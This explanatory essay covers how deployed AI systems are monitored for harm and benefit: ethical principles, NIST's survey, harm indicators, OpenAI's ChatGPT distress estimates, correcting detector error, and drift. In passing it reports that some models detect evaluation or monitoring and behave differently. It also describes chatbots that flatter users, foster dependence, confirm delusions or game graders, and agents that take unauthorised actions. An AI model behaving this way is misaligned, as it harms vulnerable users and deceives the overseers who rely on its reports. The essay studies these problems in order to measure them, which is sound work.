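# Monitoring deployed AI systems for harm and benefit: what to measure, what to disclose and how to protect privacy

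## What does it mean to monitor a deployed AI system for harm and benefit?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves in real use and what happens to the people it affects. A hospital may run software that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a school may give pupils an AI tutor, and a company may offer a chatbot that millions of people consult about their health. In each case, somebody has to find out whether the system harms people and whether it helps them. These questions reflect two duties in moral philosophy, nonmaleficence (the duty not to cause harm) and beneficence (the duty to do good).

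### Two duties from medical ethics

The terms "harm" and "benefit" reached AI through medicine. In 1979 the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which rests on four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. They deliberately separated nonmaleficence from beneficence. A year earlier the Belmont Report, in which a US national commission set out the ethics of research on human subjects, had included "do not harm" under beneficence (White, *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, 2020). On Della Croce's reading in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* (2023), Beauchamp and Childress kept the two apart because nonmaleficence requires doctors to refrain from certain acts, while beneficence requires them to act, whether by preventing harm, removing it or promoting good. Della Croce also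 stresses that the duty not to harm covers imposing a risk of harm as well as inflicting it, and that a doctor can breach it through carelessness, without intending or even knowing of any danger. By the same reasoning, an organisation that deploys an AI system and never checks on it may fail in its duty even if it means well.

The duties to avoid harm and to do good also differ in force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, rules against harm are prohibitions that everyone must follow impartially, and they provide moral reasons for legal bans. Rules of beneficence typically demand more of people but rarely justify punishing those who fall short. Some philosophers, including Bernard Gert, deny that there is any general duty to do good and accept one only where a professional role creates it. On either view, a hospital owes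 its patients benefit. It is much less clear whether the maker of a general-purpose chatbot owes its users benefit or only safety.

AI ethics adopted the medical list almost unchanged. *AI4People*, the work of a committee of twelve experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposed the four medical principles and a fifth, "explicability", which is roughly the requirement that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 sets of AI guidelines and found nonmaleficence in 60 but beneficence in only 41. They noted that the guidelines rarely define beneficence. The guidelines also disagree about who should benefit, and the proposed beneficiaries include customers, society, humanity and "all sentient creatures". Some sources suggest using customer demand to demonstrate benefit, but this is weak evidence,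 since people also want things that do nothing for them.

The duties require two different tasks. Suppose a hospital installs a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight. The predictions are accurate, no alarm sends a nurse to the wrong bed, and no patient receives a needless drug. But the nurses had already identified the same patients on their evening round, so every patient fares the same as they would have without the model. Evaluators who search for harm, however thoroughly, will find none. They can discover the lack of benefit only by comparing patients' outcomes with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same patients without the system.

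In practice, a tool that fails to help often does harm as well. Tan, Modra and Hensman (2025), in *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist*, describe a sepsis algorithm that several health services adopted before anyone had validated it robustly elsewhere. In new settings it performed poorly and raised many false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary antibiotics and blood tests. A model can also be highly accurate without bringing any benefit, yet Tan and colleagues note that most research on AI in intensive care reports performance metrics, and that only a fraction of the models have been evaluated in real use.

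### What counts as monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the practice numbered NIST AI 800-4. The survey defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and plain data collection. To keep the subject manageable, it covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, which leaves out social indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models.

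The material comes from 87 papers and from three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how common each difficulty is. The literature search stopped in June 2025, so it misses later papers.

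This sorting produced six categories of monitoring, each of which answers a different question. The right-hand column below illustrates them with a hospital tool that reads chest X-rays.

| Category | Question | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the tool find pneumonia as often as it did at launch? |
| Operational | Does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do results arrive before the doctor needs them? |
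| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Do radiologists understand its markings, or just wave them through? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Could an intruder alter the results? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant rules? | Does the hospital keep the records the law demands? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do patients end up healthier? |

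Only human factors and large-scale impacts come close to the two duties. The other four categories concern the state of the system or its legal standing, and a system can do well on all four and still harm people. Tan and colleagues describe an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, but low costs can also mean that a patient had trouble getting care, so the algorithm picked out white patients more readily than Black ones. It performed as designed and would have passed a narrow functionality check.

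Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the area. Attendees wanted to know who is using a system (for example, children, doctors or people in elder care), how users change their behaviour over time, and how to detect flattery by a chatbot. The survey offers less on large-scale impacts. It lists defining metrics for beneficial impacts on humans as an open gap, and NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the survey, repeats the point among its highlights. The field therefore has no agreed way yet to do what it calls beneficence monitoring.

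### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release, and these tests can find a fault before it hurts anybody, which monitoring can never do. But the tests cannot replace monitoring, for several reasons that Rao and colleagues give.

The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a test only samples the model's behaviour and can easily miss rare harms. If a dangerous answer occurs independently in each conversation with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). A service with a million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times daily.

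Deployed systems also reach people and places that the testers did not foresee. Lonely teenagers may turn to a homework helper, and trainees may use a tool built for specialists. Tan and colleagues describe a hypothetical intensive care unit that is about to buy an ultrasound machine with built-in AI. The published accuracy is excellent, but it turns out that the developers trained the AI only on cardiology patients in general wards, with many more of one sex than the other. The product can also change while its users and setting stay the same, since vendors add features and replace models at a pace that workshop attendees found hard to follow. Even if nobody changes the product, its performance can decline because of drift, which is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the right answer.

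The last reason for monitoring is specific to recent AI. Researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Monitoring reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a model might also detect the monitoring. Rao and colleagues list detecting such deceptive behaviour as a separate barrier.

Testing and monitoring work best as a loop. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares this loop to the routine quality control of medical imaging equipment and recommends that monitoring results inform the requirements, training and tests for the system's next version.

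### Who can see what

The evidence for such a loop is spread across several parties. The provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a school or hospital, uses the system in its own work, and the user is the person who deals with it directly. With a consumer chatbot, the provider and deployer are often the same company.

When a school uses an AI tutor, the provider knows the model's inner workings and, if the tutor runs on its servers, can see the traffic, but it does not learn whether the pupils passed their exams. The school has the exam results and hears the complaints, but knows little about the model or its latest update. A pupil sees one conversation and what follows, and cannot tell whether a bad answer was a one-off or a common error. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, the work is divided similarly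 in health care, where developers track drift and stability, adopting organisations look after safety in the workflow, and data silos hinder monitoring across organisations.

Even these partial views miss some uses of AI. According to the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on disclosure and is quoted by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and shares the information. Employers do not see the work questions that staff ask an AI service through personal accounts. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the model or monitor it centrally.

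Regulators and outside researchers have a less direct view of deployed AI systems than providers and deployers do. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) identifies oversight after deployment as the common strategy of the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and NIST's risk management framework. Much of that oversight depends on what providers and deployers observe and report about themselves. Outside researchers mostly work with what companies choose to share, and attendees at the NIST workshops complained that third-party evaluations are often done only once.

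*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the relevant information into three kinds: where models have been integrated and how much they run, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and effects follow. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should connect all three, since only connected data can link a particular use to a particular effect. Governments would need both conversation counts and injury reports, for example, because the counts don't record injuries and the reports seldom include how many other people used the system in the same way without harm.

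### Transparency, privacy and the conflict between them

Transparency here means that people outside the organisation can learn what a system does, how others use it and what monitoring has found. It is the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines, appearing in 73 of the 84 that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, although the guidelines differ widely on what to disclose. Transparency is valuable mainly because it serves other goals. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes explicability as an enabler of the other principles because it opens a system to audits of its benefits and harms. However, companies have reasons to withhold information. Workshop attendees told NIST that there is little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

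Privacy by design means building data protection into a system from the start by collecting little data, limiting its use and restricting who can see it. The guidelines reviewed by Jobin and colleagues treat it partly as a way to prevent harm, and they list violation of privacy among the main kinds of harm, along with discrimination and bodily injury. Users also appear to care about privacy. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems with different ethical features. Privacy, fairness and transparency were the most favoured of eleven principles. But the largest group, 47 per cent of participants, showed no particular preference except for responsibility, which Carroll and colleagues interpret as support for regulatory oversight.

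People therefore want both privacy and transparency, but monitoring puts the two in conflict. Detecting harm requires data about people, and collecting those data can itself harm them. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot handles suicidal users well has to examine some of the chatbot's most intimate conversations. A leak would expose those users, and knowing that somebody may be reading could stop others from confiding in the chatbot. Removing names does not fully solve the problem. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the timestamps and details in an incident report may be enough to identify a user. The conflict is most severe for small groups. Tan and colleagues note that First Nations patients in Australia may be easier to identify in a dataset because they are a minority, and they also fear that AI could unintentionally harm these patients. Monitors therefore owe a duty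 of care to the people whose data they collect, just as the companies that deploy AI do to their users. Technical methods can reduce the conflict, but they all give up some detail in exchange for protection.

### Are the principles too vague to use?

Mittelstadt (2019) makes the best-known objection to this approach in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Mittelstadt argues that medicine could make its four principles work because it had a common aim in the patient's health, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and licences and malpractice law to enforce them. AI development lacks all of these. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" then hide disagreement, since people can reasonably hold conflicting views of what they require. Turning a principle into a rule of conduct, and that rule into a technical requirement, takes a new value judgement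 at each step, and broad agreement on the principle doesn't justify any of these judgements.

Much of this objection is right, and it explains why a company can endorse beneficence without committing itself to anything. But indicators and thresholds can make a principle specific. An indicator is a defined measurement with a numerator, a denominator and a period. For the X-ray tool, "do no harm" might become the norm that the tool must not delay the treatment of pneumonia. The indicator could be the share of patients with confirmed pneumonia in a given month whose images the tool had marked as clear. The threshold could be a rule that the hospital suspends the tool if that share passes, say, 5 per cent. If the hospital then wrongly claims that the tool meets this standard, outsiders can show that the claim is false.

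Auditors have taken a similar approach for some years. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors treat failure to meet a declared principle as a risk to analyse. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) restates the two duties as claims that the system should benefit affected stakeholders and cause them no unjustified harm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for deployers about how they determine who benefits and who is harmed, and for leaders about which risk thresholds are in place and what would make them shut the system down.

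Using numbers does not entirely answer the objection, because somebody still chose to count missed pneumonia rather than false alarms, and to set the threshold at 5 per cent rather than 2. Mittelstadt warns that trying to make ethics computable can leave it shallow. Workshop attendees raised a related concern with NIST, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. Still, publishing a threshold lets patients and doctors see the value judgement behind it and dispute it. Mittelstadt also argues that principles stay empty until somebody tests them. For many deployed systems, that testing has hardly begun. The people NIST consulted were still asking how to set a performance baseline and how large a deviation from it should trigger a review.

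## Which harms should be watched for, and with which indicators?

Each kind of harm from an AI system needs its own indicator and source of data, because different harms leave different evidence. A pneumonia that the system misses eventually shows up in the patient's records. If someone comes to depend on a chatbot, there may be no evidence outside the chat. A tenant whom a screening program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved.

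### Eight harms and how to count them

The table below lists one suggested indicator for each of eight harms. The numerator and denominator cover the same period, such as a month. The delay is the usual time between the harm and when anyone could first count it. "AI agents" are systems that take actions, such as sending e-mails or changing files, as well as answering questions.

| Harm | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Delay |
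|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsafe output | Answers that an expert judges dangerous to follow | All answers in a random sample | Logged conversations, expert review | Days to weeks |
| Unequal error between groups | Confirmed cases in one group that the system missed | All confirmed cases in that group | System outputs linked to later diagnoses | Months |
| Psychological harm and dependence | Users whose conversations show distress or exclusive attachment | All active users | Automated detector, clinicians' checks, surveys | Weeks to months |
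| Over-reliance and loss of skill | Wrong suggestions that staff accept | All wrong suggestions that staff see | Later corrections, planted errors, skill tests without the AI | Weeks for reliance, years for skill |
| Privacy loss | Answers that reveal personal data to someone with no right to them | All answers in a random sample | Output scans, access logs, complaints | Hours to months |
| Misuse | Accounts with confirmed forbidden use | All active accounts | Abuse detectors, investigations, outside tips | Days to months |
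| Unwanted actions by AI agents | Tasks in which the agent did something nobody had authorised | All tasks given to agents | Action logs, complaints from outsiders | Minutes to months |
| Harm to people who are not users | Rejections that a second reviewer finds wrong | All rejections in a random sample | Case files, appeals | Months |

Several rows rely on random samples because complaints alone give a distorted picture. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. They found only a weak correlation between this share and confirmed user reports, and they point out that many harms go unreported, partly because some users were looking for the content that harms them.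 A chatbot user who asks for a dangerous diet plan and gets one also has little reason to complain.

Harmed people who are not users are the hardest to count. For example, tenants bear the errors of the screening programs their landlords use. Chatbots can also harm outsiders through their users. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a detector for chatbot answers that help a user monitor, expose or manipulate another person without permission. The victim is not part of the conversation and usually cannot report it.

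Some governments already require agencies to watch for much of what the table lists. *Statement 38*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, tells agencies to monitor for misuse and leaks of sensitive information, to assess whether human oversight works, and to trace how people use a system's outputs. It also suggests channels for contesting a result. But it lets each agency choose its own metrics, so two agencies could comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

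### Early signals and outcomes

An outcome indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as an injury or a wrongful denial of benefits. A leading signal counts events that tend to precede harm or nearly cause it. If the X-ray tool marks an image as clear and a radiologist spots the pneumonia in time, the hospital has had a near miss. Another leading signal is a rising override rate, the share of the system's suggestions that staff reject.

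Leading signals appear sooner than outcomes and in larger numbers. If radiologists catch 19 of every 20 cases that the tool misses, the hospital sees 19 near misses for each delayed treatment, and it can notice a fault while injuries are still too few to reveal it. But the link between the signal and the harm is an assumption and may be wrong.

A hospital can't tell from the override rate alone, the share of an AI tool's suggestions that staff reject, whether staff are catching the tool's errors. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 suggestions in a month, 50 of them wrong, and staff reject 40. If all 40 were wrong, staff are catching most of the errors. If all 40 were right, staff are accepting every error and rejecting good advice as well. The override rate is 4 per cent in both cases. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since the tool may have improved or staff may have stopped checking. The hospital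 can distinguish these cases only by counting rejections of right and wrong suggestions separately, which requires knowing which suggestions were right.

Outcomes avoid that problem, but they come late and often have several causes. A patient who dies of pneumonia may also have had heart disease. A hospital therefore needs leading signals so that it can act quickly, and outcomes to check that those signals still predict harm.

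Providers can rarely observe psychological harm. Akpinar and colleagues note that studies measuring it need information about the user that conversation logs don't contain, so they use detectors to count eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. These include claiming to be conscious, appealing to the user to stay because the chatbot needs them, and promising to agree whatever the evidence. A high count means that the chatbot more often behaves in ways that could harm users, but it doesn't measure how many were harmed.

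### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) counted signs of distress in what users wrote, and its figures became the best-known estimates of their kind. Platformer's newsletter column *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied those figures by ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered more than 800 million.

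| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To produce the estimates, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the properties of sensitive conversations. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. A detection system then flagged real ChatGPT conversations that matched. OpenAI says it tolerates some false alarms to find more real cases, but it gives no figures for false alarms or missed cases. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods and users change.

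Even if the detector were perfect, the numbers would be easy to misread. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so readers can't calculate it from the user figure or vice versa. A weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly share. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15 per cent, but if they were different people each week, it would be 52 times as large, or 7.8 per cent of a stable user base. The actual yearly share must lie between these extremes, and only data that follow users over time could narrow the range.

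The estimates also cannot show whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or eased anyone's distress. Distress is common among people who have never used a chatbot. Platformer cites a figure that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Someone in despair may open ChatGPT because nobody else is awake, and the conversation may then help them, harm them or change nothing. That person is counted in the 0.15 per cent in all three cases. Telling the cases apart would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without ChatGPT.

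OpenAI estimates that an update to ChatGPT reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it does not publish the failure rate before or after the update. The rate could have fallen from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent, and ten times as many people would have received a bad reply in the first case.

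Newer prevalence figures do not seem to exist. In 2025 Platformer hoped for an update within six months or a year that would show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate extended conversations, but no new estimate of how many users are in distress. A May 2026 post gives only test results. Any new estimates may not show whether the harms have fallen, because OpenAI has warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

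### Why a single message is often the wrong unit

A request for help with a letter to one's children looks ordinary unless the same person wrote the day before that they no longer wanted to live. OpenAI's May 2026 post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* covers such cases, where the warning signs build up within one conversation or are spread across several. A detector that scores each message separately will miss these cases, however accurate it is on single messages.

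OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take more account of what a user said earlier and introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In tests that imitated high-risk situations, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent in long single conversations and by 39 per cent across separate ones. For threats to other people, the gains were 16 and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting scores, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT still fails, but they suggest that earlier context contains information that the latest message lacks.

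With dependence and delusion, the harm may come from repetition. One affectionate reply from a chatbot is usually harmless, but hundreds over several months may draw a lonely person away from other people. Researchers at Stanford who studied delusional spirals in chat logs built an inventory that can flag long runs of messages, such as those that express romantic attachment or misrepresent the chatbot as sentient.

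Akpinar and colleagues still score one reply at a time, but with the aim of adding up the scores. A classifier that needs little computing power screens every reply, and a language model then rechecks the suspicious ones. On replies labelled by a human annotator, 86 per cent of the flags were right and the method found 76 per cent of the real cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. Claims to have emotions were the hardest to detect. In a collection of real conversations involving delusions, the flags clustered in the same replies and persisted from one turn to the next far more than expected by chance. This gives some support to reading the flags as a series. However, nobody had labelled those conversations for the eight behaviours, and the clustering alone does not prove that the users came to harm.

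The meaning of a published share also depends on whether it counts messages or users. If 0.03 per cent of a service's million weekly messages show heightened attachment, those 300 messages could come from 300 people who each made one warm remark, or from three people who each sent a hundred. The second case is far more alarming for the people involved. A monitor should therefore report the share of users as well as messages, and how many users show the sign week after week. Tracking users over time requires the provider to link each person's conversations, which makes the data more sensitive.

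### Counting rare events

Most of the harms that matter are rare, which makes even a good detector unreliable. A detector's sensitivity is the share of affected users it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected users it does not flag. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15 per cent are affected, and a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
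|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not affected | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12 per cent, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of unaffected users, but they outnumber affected users by 666 to 1. Treating the share of users flagged as the prevalence would give 1.13 per cent, more than seven times the true figure.

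False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At 800 million users, the same detector would produce about eight million false flags. OpenAI's detector may do much better or worse, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

If a monitor knows the two error rates, it can recover the true prevalence without knowing which flags are wrong. The flagged share consists of the affected users whom the detector catches and the unaffected users whom it flags by mistake:

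flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this equation for the prevalence gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 / 0.89 = 0.0015, which is the correct 0.15 per cent.

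The correction works only if the error rates are accurate, and for rare events specificity matters most. If the team believed specificity was 99.1 per cent instead of 99, the formula would return 0.26 per cent. At 98.9 it would return 0.04 per cent, and at 98.8 a negative number of affected users. An error in sensitivity matters much less. Believing it was 80 per cent instead of 90 would raise the result only to 0.17 per cent. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest. When one view in a thousand is of content that breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of all detections wrong. They therefore tune their detector mainly to avoid false alarms, and they recommend applying the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

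To measure specificity directly to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers would have to check about 38,000 unaffected users. Reviewing a random sample of the flags takes less work. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 11,335 flags and confirm 12 per cent, the prevalence must lie between roughly 0.12 and 0.18 per cent, provided that the sensitivity is 90 per cent. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model searched 2,977 UK police incident logs for four kinds of vulnerability, and the correction based on human review lowered the estimated prevalence of all four.

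Reviewing the cases a detector flags does not show how many it missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents that handle real transactions caught only about a fifth of the defects. At that sensitivity, a reported defect rate of 10 per cent could mean a true rate of 29 to 56 per cent, although the paper offers this range only as a rough illustration. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can correct such a result because it gives no information about how many defects there were.

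Finding the cases a detector misses requires checking people it did not flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, had clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing what the automated systems had concluded. The study set an upper limit on missed cases with the "rule of three": if a random sample of n contains no cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5 per cent, which is reassuring if the problem is common but not if it is rare. In the example above, 0.5 per cent of the unflagged users would be more than 4,900 people, compared with the 1,350 the detector found, so a sample of 600 with no cases could not rule out that the detector misses most of the affected users.

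Outsiders can test whether a monitoring system misses cases by planting some that it should detect. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts with linked parent accounts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. If alerts worked a quarter of the time, they would fail on all of twelve independent accounts only about 3 per cent of the time. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks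 of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The test is therefore good evidence that alerts fail on new accounts, but it does not establish a failure rate for teenagers in general.

### Harms visible only in aggregate

Some harms can't be detected from any single case, even by the person harmed. Suppose the X-ray tool missed 50 of 1,000 patients with confirmed pneumonia, a miss rate of 5 per cent. If it missed 36 of the 900 majority patients and 14 of the 100 minority patients, the miss rates were 4 per cent for the majority and 14 per cent for the minority. No patient could discover this difference from their own X-ray, nor could the hospital discover it from the overall miss rate.

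The hospital can find such gaps by breaking down the same data by group. Dobi and colleagues draw one random sample a day and store enough detail with it to calculate prevalence by country, part of the platform and age of content. Estimates for small groups are imprecise, however. With 14 misses among 100 patients, the true rate could be from about 8 to 22 per cent, so the hospital would know that the minority fares worse but not by how much. A breakdown also leaves out people who never appear in the data, so *Statement 38* suggests checking whether certain demographic groups are not using a system at all.

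Other harms are hard to notice because they develop slowly. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a user prone to delusions who loses touch with reality over weeks as an assistant keeps confirming distorted beliefs. Another user, already isolated, may grow attached to the assistant and withdraw from other people. A third may receive so much uncritical praise that their self-image becomes distorted. Each exchange can seem helpful to the user, who reads them one at a time. The developer has the data to see how a user's conversations change over time and to notice when many users' conversations change in similar ways.

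Lange argues from this difference that developers can owe users a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions for people who depend on them and cannot easily check their work. In Lange's view, developers take on this role when they design an assistant to seem attentive to the user's interests and the user comes to rely on it over time. Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which includes finding out what they need to know to decide well. On this argument, a developer who could detect a pattern of harm but fails to look has already breached the duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. The developer cannot excuse that failure by having built the system in a way that keeps the pattern hidden.

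Lange acknowledges that the argument has limits. The duty requires only reasonable inquiry, so developers have an interest in calling monitoring too expensive. Lange proposes that independent reviewers examine developers' cost estimates and publish their findings. Closer observation also gives the developer more power over users. Legal scholars have long disputed whether technology companies can be fiduciaries. Some doubt that anyone could enforce such duties at scale, and some fear that the label would displace stronger rules. In response, Lange limits the claim to developer-hosted assistants that people use over long periods, which excludes models that users run on their own machines.

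The most disputable claim is that an attentive manner amounts to a fiduciary promise, since users may not take a friendly tone as a commitment. But the practical conclusion holds without that claim, because a developer who ignores such a risk also breaches the ordinary duty not to harm.

### Two ways in which indicators mislead

Organisations tend to measure what is easy to measure. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. As a result, the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. Usage is easier to count, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on a regular data series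 about how often people use ChatGPT and for what range of tasks. There is no such series behind the estimates of distress.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, has the same weakness. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break. A provider can calculate both figures from timestamps without knowing what anyone wrote. But a small group can be in serious trouble even when average use is low, and a crisis can unfold in ten minutes. 凤凰网 adds that in nearly half of the teenage conversations with a break reminder, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

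Figures that would show whether the safeguards work are harder to obtain. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks how often alerts fail, how long they take to reach parents, how many families have linked their accounts, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. OpenAI would have to look for crises that its system missed to answer the first question.

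Indicators also mislead once people use them as targets. Lange distinguishes signals that track benefit to the user, which developers can safely optimise, from measures of satisfaction and engagement. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of the user's interests. Platformer reports a Stanford experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour, although the flattery made them less willing to settle arguments. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise ratings would therefore reward flattery. Engagement is a worse target, because it serves the developer's revenue and may rise when users become dependent.

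Safety indicators can fail in the same way. If a chatbot responded coldly to any mention of suicide, users would soon mention it less, and the share of users with suicidal conversations would fall even though they were no safer. A subtler problem is training on the measure. OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to teach ChatGPT how to respond and to grade its responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on difficult mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between August and October 2025, so the failure rate fell by about 90 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the reduction in real traffic was 65 per cent over the same versions. The model may have learned to satisfy the graders, but a larger gain on the test was likely anyway because OpenAI built it from cases that its earlier models handled badly. In either case, publishing only the test score would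 have overstated the improvement for users.

A partial remedy is to keep the measurement separate from whatever the company optimises. Pinterest uses the models that enforce its rules to help choose which content to sample, but never uses their scores to decide whether an item counts as a violation. Experts regularly check the system that makes that decision. A chatbot provider could similarly ask outside clinicians to read a new random sample of conversations each month and judge it by criteria the provider does not use in training.

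## How can a monitor tell that a system has got worse?

An indicator rarely has the same value two months in a row. Suppose the X-ray tool was correct on 90 per cent of images in March and 88 per cent in April. The tool may have got worse, the hospital may have seen different patients, or the difference may be chance. If the hospital cannot tell which explanation is right, it will either ignore real failures or waste staff time on false alarms.

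### Three kinds of drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts drift into three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the right answer stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. In label shift, a condition becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look the same as before, as with flu in winter. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. For example, new treatment guidelines may improve care so much that symptoms which used to predict a bad outcome no longer do.

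Some changes fit more than one kind of shift. Dolin and colleagues list a new laboratory test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, under covariate shift, because its readings are not comparable with those from the old test. But if the same reading now indicates a different amount of damage, the relationship between the reading and the right answer has changed too.

A change in the data does not always change performance. If the X-ray tool is equally accurate for young and old patients, an ageing population does not change its accuracy. Suppose instead that it is right for 92 per cent of patients under 65 and 88 per cent of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from a half to three quarters, overall accuracy falls from 90 to 89 per cent, even though accuracy within each age group is unchanged.

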